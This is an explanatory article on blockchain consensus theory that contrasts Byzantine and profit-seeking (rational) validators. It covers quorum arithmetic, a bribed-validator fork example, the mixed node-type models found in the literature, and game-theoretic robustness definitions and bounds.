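# Rational and Byzantine nodes in blockchain consensus

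## Why is it not enough to sort nodes into honest and faulty?

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep together. Nodes gather transactions into blocks, and every block contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous block's contents, so a change to an old block breaks the link to everything after it. No central operator decides which block comes next, so the nodes need a procedure for settling this, called a consensus protocol.

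Consensus theory predates blockchains by decades and traditionally recognises two kinds of node. Honest nodes follow the protocol. Byzantine nodes may do anything, including crashing, staying silent, or sending contradictory messages to different nodes. The name comes from a 1982 parable about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. This division works well for machines that break or are taken over by attackers, but it fits blockchains badly because blockchains pay their nodes and the records the nodes vote on are worth money. A rational node, whose owner wants to earn as much as possible, will usually follow the protocol but abandon it when doing so earns more.

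### What consensus has to guarantee

Coins on a blockchain are only entries in the record, so an owner can try to give the same coin to two people, which is called a double-spend. A bank prevents this by keeping the only ledger that counts. In *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto (2008) proposed replacing the bank with a network of computers that puts all transactions into one order that anyone can check. When that order fails, someone loses money. *Rationality-proof consensus* (Martin and Jung, 2018) describes an attacker who controlled a majority of the computing power behind the currency Bitcoin Gold, deposited coins at an exchange, sent the same coins to its own wallet, and may have taken $18.6 million.

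*CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2025) defines a blockchain as safe if, of any two honest nodes' ledgers, one is always a prefix of the other. One node may lag behind another, but their ledgers never conflict. Safety alone is not enough, since a protocol under which nobody ever accepts a block is safe. A protocol also needs liveness, meaning that every valid transaction that all honest nodes have seen eventually enters every honest node's ledger.

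Validity ties the outcome to what the nodes proposed. This excludes one more empty solution, in which the nodes always agree on a value the designer fixed in advance. For a single decision, *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) requires that if all nodes start with the same value, that value is the result. On a blockchain, validity also means that accepted blocks contain only valid transactions, so nobody spends coins they do not have.

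The difficulty of reaching consensus depends on the network. Under synchrony, every message arrives within a known time Δ, so a node that stays silent for too long must be faulty. Under asynchrony, no such bound exists, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one node might crash. Dwork and her co-authors introduced partial synchrony as a middle ground. In the version most relevant to blockchains, messages arrive within Δ only after some moment that no node can recognise, called the global stabilisation time. Until then, an attacker can delay messages for as long as it likes.

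Under partial synchrony, a protocol must be correct for every possible stabilisation time. Any disagreement between two honest nodes happens at a definite time, and the network could always stabilise afterwards, so a correct protocol can never let honest nodes disagree, however late messages arrive. Only liveness may wait for the network to recover. Castro and Liskov (1999) wanted this property in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* because attackers generally find it easier to slow a machine down than to break into it, and delays alone can make a protocol unsafe if its safety depends on punctual messages.

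### Why four nodes can survive one traitor

In the protocols considered here, nodes vote on blocks. A block becomes final when it collects a quorum, which is a fixed number q of signed votes. Those signatures form a quorum certificate that anyone can check. Let n be the number of nodes and f the number of Byzantine nodes the protocol is designed to tolerate.

The quorum size q can be at most n − f, because otherwise the f Byzantine nodes could stop the chain by not voting. It must also be large enough that two conflicting certificates cannot both exist. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n nodes, and if that overlap is larger than f, it contains at least one honest node, which votes for only one block at each position in the chain. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) gives this condition as 2q − n > f. Substituting q = n − f gives n > 3f, so the smallest workable committee has n = 3f + 1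 nodes and a quorum of 2f + 1.

If f = 1, then n = 4 and q = 3, so any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 nodes. At most one of these is Byzantine, so at least one is honest and has voted only once. This argument is still the first lemma in the safety proof of *Cassandra* (2026).

With only three nodes, no protocol can tolerate a Byzantine node if messages can be very slow. Dwork and her co-authors prove this with a scenario that can be shown using three nodes called Left, Middle and Right. Left starts with the value 0, Right starts with 1, Middle is Byzantine, and messages between Left and Right are very slow. The protocol has to survive one dead node, so Left cannot wait for Right forever. Middle behaves towards Left as an honest node with value 0 would. As far as Left can tell, everyone might have started with 0 and Right might just be slow, in which case validity requires the answer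 0. So Left decides 0. Middle also behaves towards Right as an honest node with value 1 would, so Right decides 1 and the two honest nodes disagree. Signatures do not prevent this, because Middle only has to sign its own messages. Replacing each node with a group of up to f nodes extends the proof to every n up to 3f.

The limit applies under partial synchrony. If message delay has a known bound and signatures can't be forged, some protocols can tolerate any number of Byzantine nodes. Protocols that don't rely on a known bound need a larger share of honest nodes.

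### Deposits, rewards and penalties

Anyone can start a thousand nodes, so an open blockchain cannot give each node one vote. Under proof of stake, a node must lock up a deposit of coins, called its stake, to become a validator and vote. Its voting power is proportional to its stake. Bitcoin instead uses proof of work, in which nodes compete by computation. For simplicity, theorists usually assume that every validator locks up the same amount, so they can count validators instead of stake.

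According to the documentation of Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake chain, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, validators earn ether, the chain's currency, for proposing blocks and for timely votes that agree with the majority. A validator that misses one of the two votes that count towards finality loses as much as the vote would have earned. The penalty is harsher for equivocation, which means signing two conflicting blocks for the same position in the chain. The two signatures are enough to prove the offence, and the protocol then slashes the validator, confiscating part of its stake and expelling it. A validator with 32 ether that offends alone loses 0.0078125 ether at once, and its stake drains slowly over the 36 days of its removal. Halfway through, it pays a further penalty that grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time, and it can lose its whole stake if many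 validators offend together. *Part 2* of the eth2book.info handbook describes the effect as a price on reverting finality.

A price deters only those who find it too high. That is where the classical argument gives way.

### One validator who can be bought

Keep the four nodes and the quorum of three. A and B are honest and M is Byzantine. The fourth, R, is rational. One Byzantine node is exactly what the protocol can survive on paper. Avarikioti and her co-authors on *CoBRA* describe the general attack; with four nodes it runs like this:

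1. M has its turn to propose a block. It sends block X to A and a conflicting block Y to B, while messages between A and B are still on their way. X contains a payment from R to one merchant, and Y spends the same coins at another.
2. A votes for X and B votes for Y. Each has voted once, as the protocol requires.
3. M and R sign both blocks.
4. A now holds a certificate for X with the signatures of A, M and R, and B holds one for Y with the signatures of B, M and R. Both accept, and both merchants hand over their goods.

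The two quorums overlap in two nodes, as the arithmetic requires, and one of them, R, is not Byzantine. The proof concludes that such a node would never sign twice because it assumes that every node outside the Byzantine set follows the rules. *The Honest Quorum Problem* makes this assumption explicit by allowing only Byzantine validators to equivocate.

The attack also works on larger committees. Avarikioti and colleagues show that with t Byzantine, k rational and h honest nodes, it works whenever t + k + ⌊h/2⌋ is at least the quorum q. For example, in a committee of 100 validators with 33 Byzantine, one rational and 66 honest, the quorum is 67. If the honest validators are split into halves of 33, each half needs 34 more signatures, which the Byzantine nodes and the rational one supply by signing twice. The attack needs f + 1 validators willing to sign twice, whatever their motives, so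 34 rational nodes could carry it out with no Byzantine nodes at all.

Liveness is just as fragile. If M stops voting, every block needs votes from A, B and R, so R can sell its veto, for instance by refusing to sign any block that contains a certain person's transactions. It is also cheaper to bribe R to stay silent than to equivocate, because a missing vote isn't proof of misbehavior and loses R little money.

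### When does R say yes?

Game theory provides terms for describing R's choice. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation. Utility is a number that ranks the outcomes for that player. Researchers mostly treat a validator's utility as money, calculated as rewards plus illicit gains minus penalties. A best response is a strategy that yields the highest utility given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

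Suppose, with invented numbers, that R earns 1 coin for following the protocol, has a stake of 10 to lose, and can double-spend 25. R's utility then depends on M:

| | R follows the protocol | R signs both blocks |
|---|---|---|
| M follows the protocol | +1 | −10 |
| M signs both blocks | +1 | 25 − 10 = +15 |

If M follows the protocol, a second signature from R cannot complete a second certificate, so R would lose its stake and gain nothing. Following the protocol is then R's best response, and "everybody follows" is a Nash equilibrium. But M is Byzantine and could sign twice, in which case R's best response is to sign twice as well. Even if M were rational with the same payoffs as R, "both sign twice" would also be an equilibrium. A proof that no node gains by deviating alone therefore does not show that two nodes cannot gain by deviating together.

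A gain of 25 is plausible with a stake of 10 because the stake is fixed, while R can double-spend its other coins with as many merchants as it can find before the fork is discovered. Under partial synchrony, R might also withdraw its deposit before the evidence reaches anyone who could act on it. Even if R had nothing worth double-spending, any bribe above 11 coins would exceed the stake and reward it loses in this example.

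The old theorem still holds if we count R as Byzantine, but there are then two Byzantine nodes and the committee must grow to seven. However, the only difference between R and the other nodes, A and B, is that somebody has made R an offer. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) described this problem before blockchains existed, in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. They studied services such as shared backup, where the participants answer to no common authority, and argued that if every node might gain by cheating, no bound on the number of faults can be justified. They also rejected a model with only selfish nodes, since a single broken machine that ignores its own interest may be enough to wreck such a system. They therefore included both kinds of misbehaviour in one model.

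### Why a company's database did not have this problem

Castro and Liskov built their protocol for replicated services and tested it on a file system. They were concerned about intruders and software bugs, and assumed that nodes fail independently. To make that assumption plausible, they advised giving each machine different software, a different root password and a different administrator. This is sensible where one organisation owns all the copies, because a company gains nothing when one copy of its database contradicts the others. An employee who corrupts a copy is a rare case, and can be counted with the hacked machines among the f faulty nodes that the protocol tolerates.

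Validators are strangers who joined for the income, can modify the software they run, and may own the coins whose transfers they certify. Most importantly, their temptations are not independent. An offer that appeals to one profit-seeking validator appeals to the others, even if they all use different passwords. Martin and Jung give an example that requires no bribe. When rewards are shared in proportion to stake, each newcomer reduces everyone else's share, so all existing validators have the same reason to leave the newcomer's deposit out of their blocks.

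The theoretical gap does not depend on how often validators act on such reasons. Martin and Jung concede that selfish deviation is less evident than outright attack, and their main example is a group of Bitcoin miners who skipped checking transactions to save time. But *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) points out that an honest supermajority can disappear without anyone turning malicious, because deviating has become more profitable, and a proof that assumes the supermajority then offers no guarantee.

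Distinguishing rational from Byzantine nodes also helps defenders. Martin and Jung list the Bitcoin Gold theft among Byzantine attacks, although the thief was presumably after the money. That label does no harm when counting bad nodes, but it hides a weakness that a designer could use. A thief can be deterred by making the attack unprofitable, which would not stop a saboteur.

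## What kinds of node do the mixed models assume?

Papers that model both Byzantine and profit-seeking nodes all use the word "rational", but they define it differently. They differ on whether a rational node may collude with a Byzantine one, what it wants, how much of that the designer knows, and whether some nodes must stay honest whatever they are offered. A proof that assumes 30 rational validators act separately does not cover the case where they collude.

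### Byzantine, altruistic and rational

Most later models start from BAR, which Aiyer and colleagues proposed for shared services and named after its three types of node: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic nodes are the honest ones. A rational node maximises a utility function that the designer knows, which is the node's gains from the service minus its costs, such as bandwidth, computing time and the threat of punishment.

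A Byzantine node may be a broken machine, or it may be pursuing a utility function that the designer does not know, for instance one that rewards harming others. Whether a node counts as rational or Byzantine therefore depends on what the designer knows about it as well as on its utility function.

Aiyer and colleagues add assumptions that make rational nodes easier to predict. Each rational node expects that there are f Byzantine nodes and that they will act in whatever way hurts it most. If deviating and complying would benefit it equally, it complies, because deviating takes effort. If the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, all rational nodes follow it. Rational nodes do not collude, and any that collude count as Byzantine. Under these assumptions, up to (n − 2)/3 of the nodes may be Byzantine and all the rest rational, so the model needs no altruistic nodes. In *BAR Games*, Clement, Napper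 and colleagues explain that the designers wanted to allow for so many rational nodes because nobody can say how many will deviate when doing so might only require downloading a program from a website.

A protocol can handle rational nodes in two ways. An incentive-compatible protocol keeps its guarantees and makes following the rules exactly the best choice for every rational node. A BAR-tolerant protocol only has to keep its guarantees whatever rational nodes do, so a node may take shortcuts that do no damage. Every incentive-compatible protocol is therefore BAR-tolerant, but a BAR-tolerant protocol may not be incentive-compatible.

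Aiyer and colleagues tested the model with BAR-B, a backup service for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory, who store copies of each other's files. An owner cuts a file into chunks, encrypts them and sends them to other members, who return signed receipts. The chunks contain some redundancy, so the owner can rebuild the file even if a few are lost. When the owner asks for a chunk and shows the receipt, the holder must normally return it, or prove that the 30-day storage lease has run out or that the owner has since replaced the chunk. Any other signed answer proves that the holder broke the rules, and the members expel it. Silence is harder to punish, because the owner cannot prove that the request arrived. The owner can therefore send the request through a log that the members maintain by consensus, so every member can see whether an answer came in time.

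The underlying consensus protocol is Castro and Liskov's, modified to remove even small incentives to deviate. A node that has received a proposal late could save bandwidth by sending a short timeout message instead of passing the proposal on, and nobody could prove that it lied. Aiyer and colleagues therefore made the timeout message as long as the longest possible proposal. A slow proposer also has a reason to obstruct the other nodes while they replace its proposal with an empty one, so the protocol excludes it from those steps, which requires 3f + 2 nodes instead of 3f + 1. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data after three of them failed.

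BAR-B assumes that nodes want to save bandwidth and disk space. Their utility depends on how much work they do, not on who requested it or the order in which it happens. Clement and colleagues go further and assume that a node benefits only if safety and liveness hold. Both assumptions suit a backup service but not a payment ledger, where a double-spender wants to corrupt the order of transactions and profits from breaking safety.

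### Dropping the altruists

*Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) applies the BAR model to committees that vote on blocks, but removes the altruistic type. Members are either rational or Byzantine. Byzantine members try to do as much damage as they can, regardless of what they lose. A rational member decides whether to propose a valid block, whether to check other members' blocks and whether to vote. Checking and voting take resources, and the member suffers a loss if the committee accepts an invalid block.

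This model is about laziness more than theft. In it, all other members see the same behaviour from a Byzantine member. This assumption makes the game easier to solve but rules out the fork attack, in which M has to show block X to A and block Y to B.

McMenamin, Daza and Pontecorvi (2020), in *Achieving State Machine Replication without Honest Players*, also leave out honest nodes, arguing that honesty becomes more expensive as the coins at stake gain value. A single adversary controls the Byzantine nodes, whose utility is unknown. Rational nodes have a known utility, the amount of stake they own on the chain. The paper presents a protocol and proves it secure in this model.

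Unlike BAR's rational nodes, those of McMenamin and colleagues choose at random between strategies with equal payoffs. A protocol that needs everyone to call heads must therefore give heads a strictly higher payoff than tails. Each rational node also assumes that all the others are rational, whereas a BAR node expects f Byzantine ones. McMenamin and colleagues chose this assumption because a node that knew an adversary might destroy the system, and expected a huge loss if that happened, would always follow the protocol, making the proof trivial. They consider that unrealistic, since profit-seekers on Ethereum already deviate for small gains.

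In neither of these models does a rational node make a deal with a Byzantine one.

### Rational nodes that join a coalition

*TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) allows rational and Byzantine nodes to collude. Its committee contains k rational nodes, t Byzantine nodes and an honest majority. The rational and Byzantine nodes know who is who and can plan a fork together. If the fork succeeds, the coalition gains at most G in total. The Byzantine nodes give up their share, so each rational node receives at most G/k. For example, if a coalition with 30 rational nodes steals 600 coins, each rational node gets 20, however many Byzantine nodes helped. This assumption is cautious because it gives rational nodes the largest reward for joining that the stolen amount allows. The model also assumes that rational nodes are interested only in causing a fork, not in stopping the chain or approving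 invalid values.

Srivastava and Gujar (2024), in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, relax that restriction by dividing rational nodes according to what they want:

- Type 3 profits if the chain halts, if it censors certain transactions, or if it forks.
- Type 2 profits from censorship or a fork, but loses if the chain halts.
- Type 1 profits only from a fork. These are the rational nodes of *TRAP*.
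- Type 0 loses from all three, though it may still skip work such as checking blocks.

A node gains a fixed amount α from an outcome it wants and loses α from one it doesn't. It can follow the protocol, stay silent or sign two conflicting messages, and it forfeits its deposit only if somebody can prove that it deviated. Nobody can prove that a silent node deviated, since it looks the same as a crashed one. This is why the types matter, and Srivastava and Gujar prove that their protocol cannot offer the same protection against types 2 and 3 as against type 1. When a committee contains several types, they analyse it as if all its rational nodes were of the highest-numbered type present. Even their honest nodes stop participating if taking part no longer pays.

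In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti and colleagues define rational validators by their profit instead of by a preferred outcome. Up to a third of the validators are Byzantine, some are rational, and more than a third must be honest. *CoBRA* treats the costs of running a validator and of voting as negligible, so it leaves out the laziness that Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues study. A validator's profit then depends on rewards, penalties and whatever it can earn by censoring or double-spending. Rational validators may collude with each other and with Byzantine ones if that earns them strictly more.

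Rational validators count only profits that the blockchain's own ledger guarantees, so an attacker's promise to pay later does not influence them. A validator swayed by an outside mechanism that enforces payment without requiring trust counts as Byzantine, according to a footnote in the paper.

*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti et al.) includes bribes in the utility function, alongside rewards and the gains from an attack. It also gives the adversary a budget of unstaked coins, whereas the adversary in *CoBRA* has staked everything it owns. Of 3f + 1 validators, f are Byzantine and the other 2f + 1 are rational. The model requires only one honest party, a full node that stores quorum certificates and provides them on request but has no stake or vote.

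### Nodes that attack for reasons nobody knows

To write down a utility function, researchers must guess how much a node could gain. Some avoid this by describing only what a node attacks.

*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) introduced the alive-but-corrupt node, which will do anything to break safety but helps keep the chain running if it cannot. They reason that a double-spend can make money, while halting the chain usually earns validators nothing and loses them their fees. The proofs do not depend on the amounts involved. They treat an alive-but-corrupt node as Byzantine when proving safety and as honest when proving liveness.

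Their protocol for synchronous networks shows the benefit. Let B be the Byzantine share of the nodes, P the alive-but-corrupt share and q the share needed for a quorum. Safety requires B + P < q, so that every quorum contains an honest node. Liveness requires only B ≤ 1 − q, because the alive-but-corrupt nodes will vote. With a quorum of 70%, the protocol can withstand 30% Byzantine nodes and almost 40% alive-but-corrupt ones at once. New protocols still use the idea. *Orcaella* (2026) lets cautious clients wait two extra message delays before accepting a block, to gain protection against additional alive-but-corrupt nodes that equivocate.

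The assumption that these nodes attack only when they can win is weak, because a node would have to know whether enough others will join in. *ZLB* (2020) drops this condition and calls the resulting type deceitful. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) gives the full definition. A deceitful node may send conflicting messages, meaning ones that could help split the honest nodes, and may keep doing so even if every attempt fails. It can also follow the protocol for a while, but it deviates in no other way. A benign node is faulty but never sends conflicting messages. It might crash or send outdated messages. A node that equivocates and then crashes is neither deceitful nor benign, so it is Byzantine.

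The distinction changes how many faulty nodes a committee can survive. Let d be the number of deceitful nodes and b the number of benign ones. Two quorums overlap in at least 2q − n nodes, and for safety this overlap must be larger than t + d, the number of nodes that might sign twice. For liveness, a quorum must be able to form without the t + b nodes that might stay silent, so q can be at most n − t − b. Substituting this into the safety condition gives 2(n − t − b) − n > t + d, which simplifies to

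n > 3t + d + 2b.

A committee of 100 can tolerate either 33 Byzantine nodes, the classical limit, or 33 deceitful and 33 benign nodes together, with only 34 honest ones. Deceitful nodes do not appear in the liveness condition because their signatures are evidence of their misbehavior, so the protocol excludes them and continues. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol can do better under partial synchrony.

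Deceitful nodes are harder to deter than rational ones. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2023) points out that a result about rational nodes holds only if the nodes have the utilities it assumes, while a deceitful node always wants disagreement. No deposit is large enough to deter a deceitful node, so the voting rules have to stop it. *WIP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) uses both types for this reason. In committees of 5f + 1 nodes, an extra round of messages stops coalitions of up to about 60%, whatever their members want. The analysis needs a formula for what rational nodes earn only when coalitions are larger than that.

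### An attacker with a price

The last type has all the powers of a Byzantine adversary and a utility function. In *SoK*, a survey of security and game theory, Azouvi and Hicks (2019) explain that security researchers usually assume an adversary that wants to break the system whatever it loses by doing so, while game theorists assume players that weigh their gains. Some cryptographers have combined the two approaches. In Rational Protocol Design, a framework by Garay and others, the designer publishes a protocol, and the attacker then chooses any feasible program to attack it. The protocol is secure if the attacker gains no more from the best attack than from leaving the protocol alone. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, a related type, will cheat in any way provided that it does not get caught.

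Unlike a coalition of rational nodes, this attacker is a single decision-maker controlling many nodes. Its nodes do not have to trust each other or divide the proceeds, so rewarding one of them for betraying the rest achieves nothing.

### One bribe, many labels

R, the rational validator from the four-node example, earns 1 coin for following the protocol and has a stake of 10 coins to lose. Someone offers R money worth 15 coins to sign two conflicting blocks. The money is held in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money) on another blockchain, which pays R automatically once it receives both signatures. Even after losing its stake, R would be 5 coins ahead, compared with 1 for following the protocol, so it signs. The last column of the table shows what kind of node R is in this case.

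| Model | Node types | May rational and Byzantine nodes collude? | Is the utility known? | Honest nodes needed? | Bribed R is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, Aiyer and colleagues | Byzantine, altruistic, rational | No | Yes: benefits and costs of the service | No | Byzantine |
| Two types, Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues | Byzantine, rational | No | Yes: rewards, effort, harm from invalid blocks | No | Outside the model |
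| Two types, McMenamin and colleagues | Byzantine, rational | No | Yes: stake on the chain | No | Byzantine |
| *TRAP*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli | Byzantine, rational, honest | Yes | Yes: a share of a bounded gain | A majority | Rational, if G covers the bribe |
| Types 0 to 3, Srivastava and Gujar | Byzantine, four rational types, honest | Yes | Yes: set by type | A majority | Rational, type 1 or higher |
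| *CoBRA*, Avarikioti and colleagues | Byzantine, rational, honest | Yes | Yes: profit guaranteed on the ledger | More than a third | Byzantine |
| *Playing the SMR Game*, Avarikioti and colleagues | Byzantine, rational | Yes | Yes: profit including bribes | No validator, but one full node | Rational |
| Alive-but-corrupt, Malkhi and colleagues | Byzantine, alive-but-corrupt, honest | No rational nodes | No | Yes | Alive-but-corrupt, if the fork can succeed |
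| *Basilic*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli | Byzantine, deceitful, benign, honest | No rational nodes | No | Yes | Deceitful |
| Rational Protocol Design, in Azouvi and Hicks | One attacker, honest parties | The attacker directs its nodes | Yes: the attacker's | Yes | The attacker's tool |

Even papers that use the same labels can define them differently. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) sorts Ethereum's validators by the BAR categories, but it defines a rational validator as one that accepts any profitable bribe and an altruistic validator as one that refuses bribes. Aiyer and colleagues would call the validator that accepts bribes Byzantine, because it colludes.

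The entry for *CoBRA* depends on which ledger guarantees the 15 coins. R would be rational if the blockchain's own ledger guaranteed them. The guarantee comes from another chain, so R is Byzantine, although it signs the same two blocks for the same profit. This rule makes sense for bribes backed only by a promise, since R would certainly lose its stake and might never receive the money. It makes less sense for a contract that pays automatically. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues have written such contracts for Ethereum, although theirs pay only for behaviour that the protocol does not slash.

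A designer can account for bribes and outside profits either in the utility function or by counting bribed validators as Byzantine. Putting them in the utility function requires estimating amounts of money. The proof then holds only while the amount stolen stays below G, or the briber's budget below some limit, and an attacker who also bets on the coin's price falling may exceed either. Counting bribed validators as Byzantine requires estimating how many will accept. A committee of 100 with 33 Byzantine, 33 rational and 34 honest validators is just within the limits of *CoBRA*. If a contract on another chain offers every validator more than its stake, all 33 rational validators become Byzantine at once, and the theorem no longer applies because the committee has 66 Byzantine validators and the theorem allows only 33. Aiyer and colleagues introduced rational nodes because nobody could justify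 a bound on the number of nodes open to temptation, and counting bribed validators as Byzantine requires such a bound again.

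## When does a protocol count as safe against both kinds at once?

In classical theory, a proof must show that safety and liveness hold whatever the f Byzantine nodes do. It is harder to decide what a proof should show when some nodes are rational, because what they do depends on what they expect from the others. A Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, is not enough. In the four-node example, "everybody follows" was a Nash equilibrium, but M and R could still fork the chain together.

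### What a Nash equilibrium leaves out

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies alone, but the definition doesn't cover players who switch together or players who switch even though they lose by it.

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives a game that shows why joint switching matters. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the payoffs depend on how many choose 1:

| Players who choose 1 | Payoff for choosing 1 | Payoff for choosing 0 |
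|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 0 |
| Three or more | 0 | 0 |

Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. But if two players switch together, they double their payoffs and everyone else gets nothing. Forking a chain works the same way when one double-signer cannot do it but two can.

Halpern's other game is about players who act against their own interest. A group sits at a bargaining table, and each player can stay or leave:

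| Players who leave | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | – |
| One or more | 0 | 1 |

No group of any size gains by leaving, since its members would each get 1 instead of 2. But if a single player leaves anyway, perhaps because its connection failed, everyone who stays gets 0.

### Resilience, immunity and robustness

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, turned these two weaknesses into definitions. Let σ be the strategies the protocol prescribes and uᵢ the expected utility of node i. Let K be any group of at most k rational nodes and T any separate group of at most t Byzantine nodes.

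A protocol is k-resilient if no group K gains by switching together to other strategies φ while the rest follow the protocol. For the members i of K,

uᵢ(φ, σ) ≤ uᵢ(σ, σ),

where the first place in the brackets shows what the group plays and the second what everyone else plays. With k = 1 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Halpern's number game is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

A protocol is t-immune if the nodes outside T never end up worse off, whatever strategies τ the nodes in T choose. For every node j outside T,

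uⱼ(τ, σ) ≥ uⱼ(σ, σ).

Resilience concerns the payoffs of the nodes that deviate, while immunity concerns the payoffs of the other nodes. The bargaining game is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune.

A protocol is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and if, in addition, deviating does not pay for K whatever T does:

uᵢ(φ, τ, σ) ≤ uᵢ(σ, τ, σ).

The three places now give the strategies of K, T and the remaining nodes. The Byzantine strategy τ is the same on both sides, so the sides differ only in whether K follows the protocol or deviates. This strategy may be designed to help K. In the four-node example, let K = {R} and T = {M}, and suppose M signs both blocks. R earns 1 by following the protocol and 15 by signing both blocks, so the protocol is not (1, 1)-robust.

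For a group K of several nodes, the weak form of the inequality, which dates to the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1959, requires that at least one member fail to gain. The strong form requires that no member gain. Suppose a deviation earns one node 10 coins and loses its partner 1 coin. The weak form allows this deviation because the partner would refuse to take part. But the winner could pay the partner 2 coins, and then both would profit. Abraham and his co-authors chose the strong form because one player may have hijacked several nodes, may threaten the others, or may promise them side payments. All three are plausible among validators. The 2006 paper calls the strong form k-resilience, while later papers by the same group use that name for the weak form and add the word "strongly" for the strong one.

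Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, also let the members of a group talk privately while they deviate. This matters because some equilibria hold only if the deviators cannot share information. In one of their four-player games, a player can pass for a payoff of 1 or guess another player's secret bit, earning 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong. Passing is best for everyone if the owner of the bit cannot communicate, but if the owner can send even one message, three of the players gain by deviating.

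The ε version, ε-(k, t)-robustness, allows a deviating group to gain up to ε. Protocols that use cryptography need this because an attacker always has a tiny chance of guessing a key. The assumption is that nodes will not bother to work out a deviation worth so little. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli adopted this version for *TRAP*, which adds a reward for rational nodes that betray a coalition.

Every game with finitely many players and moves has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random, but many games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium.

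### Why a threat needs enough nodes behind it

The 2006 paper shows how a threat can make a group follow a protocol. Several nodes each hold a share of a secret number and need all the shares to recover it. Each node wants the secret and may want to be the only one to get it. If the nodes are all supposed to reveal their shares at once, a node that withholds its own learns the secret while the others don't.

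The solution is to exchange shares over many rounds. In each round, the nodes receive fresh shares that encode the real secret with probability α and otherwise encode zero, which everybody knows is not the secret. Before the exchange, nobody can tell which of the two the shares encode. If any share is missing, all nodes stop for good.

Say a node gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 0 if nobody does, and 4 if it alone does. By holding back its share, it gets 4 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so it expects 4α. Following earns 1, so holding back does not pay if α is at most 1/4. The general condition is

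α ≤ (u(all) − u(none)) / (m − u(none)),

where m is the most that a node could earn. The nodes need 1/α rounds on average, so a larger temptation makes the protocol slower. Because the shares of even n − 1 nodes reveal nothing, the threat works against any coalition that leaves out at least one node.

Stopping for good is an example of a punishment strategy, which is something the remaining nodes can do that makes every deviating rational node worse off than if it had followed the protocol. The 2006 definition requires the threat to work whenever more than t nodes carry it out. The 2007 paper explains why a smaller number cannot be enough. If k + t nodes deviate, n − k − t nodes are left to punish them. If that is at most t, then immunity already guarantees that so few nodes cannot lower the payoff of anyone who follows the protocol. The deviators can therefore go back to following it and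 lose nothing. A punishment strategy can exist only if

n − k − t > t, which means n > k + 2t.

The paper prints the limit as 2k + t, but its argument gives k + 2t. Since n = t + k + h, this condition requires honest nodes to outnumber Byzantine ones. A committee of 100 with 33 Byzantine nodes can tolerate up to 33 rational ones. With 34, only 33 honest nodes remain, which is too few.

Slashing is more selective because it penalizes only the proven offenders, but it still depends on enough nodes being willing to include the evidence in a block.

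### Replacing the trusted middleman

Many problems become simple with a mediator, a trusted party that collects messages from everyone and sends back answers. In consensus, the nodes send their values to the mediator, which returns the majority value. A bank that keeps the only ledger plays this role for payments. Game theorists have long asked when players can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. They call this "cheap talk" because the messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and aren't binding.

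Abraham and his co-authors answered this question for robust equilibria. If a game has a (k, t)-robust equilibrium with a mediator, their theorems give the number of nodes that can always reproduce the same outcomes without one. The 2006 and 2007 papers cover synchronous networks, and *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) covers asynchronous ones. The last column of the table gives the largest number of rational nodes that a committee of 100 can include along with 20 Byzantine ones.

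| Network | Nodes needed | Other conditions | Largest k if n = 100, t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3(k + t) | None | 13 |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment strategy, known utilities | 19 |
| Synchronous | n > 2(k + t) | Broadcast that reaches everyone identically, error ε | 29 |
| Synchronous | n > k + 3t | Cryptography, error ε | 39 |
| Synchronous | n > k + 2t | Cryptography, punishment strategy, known utilities, error ε | 59 |
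| Synchronous | n > k + t | Cryptography, public keys known in advance, error ε | 79 |
| Asynchronous | n > 4(k + t) | None | 4 |
| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 4t | Punishment strategy, known utilities | 6 |
| Asynchronous | n > 3(k + t) | Error ε | 13 |
| Asynchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment strategy, known utilities, error ε | 19 |

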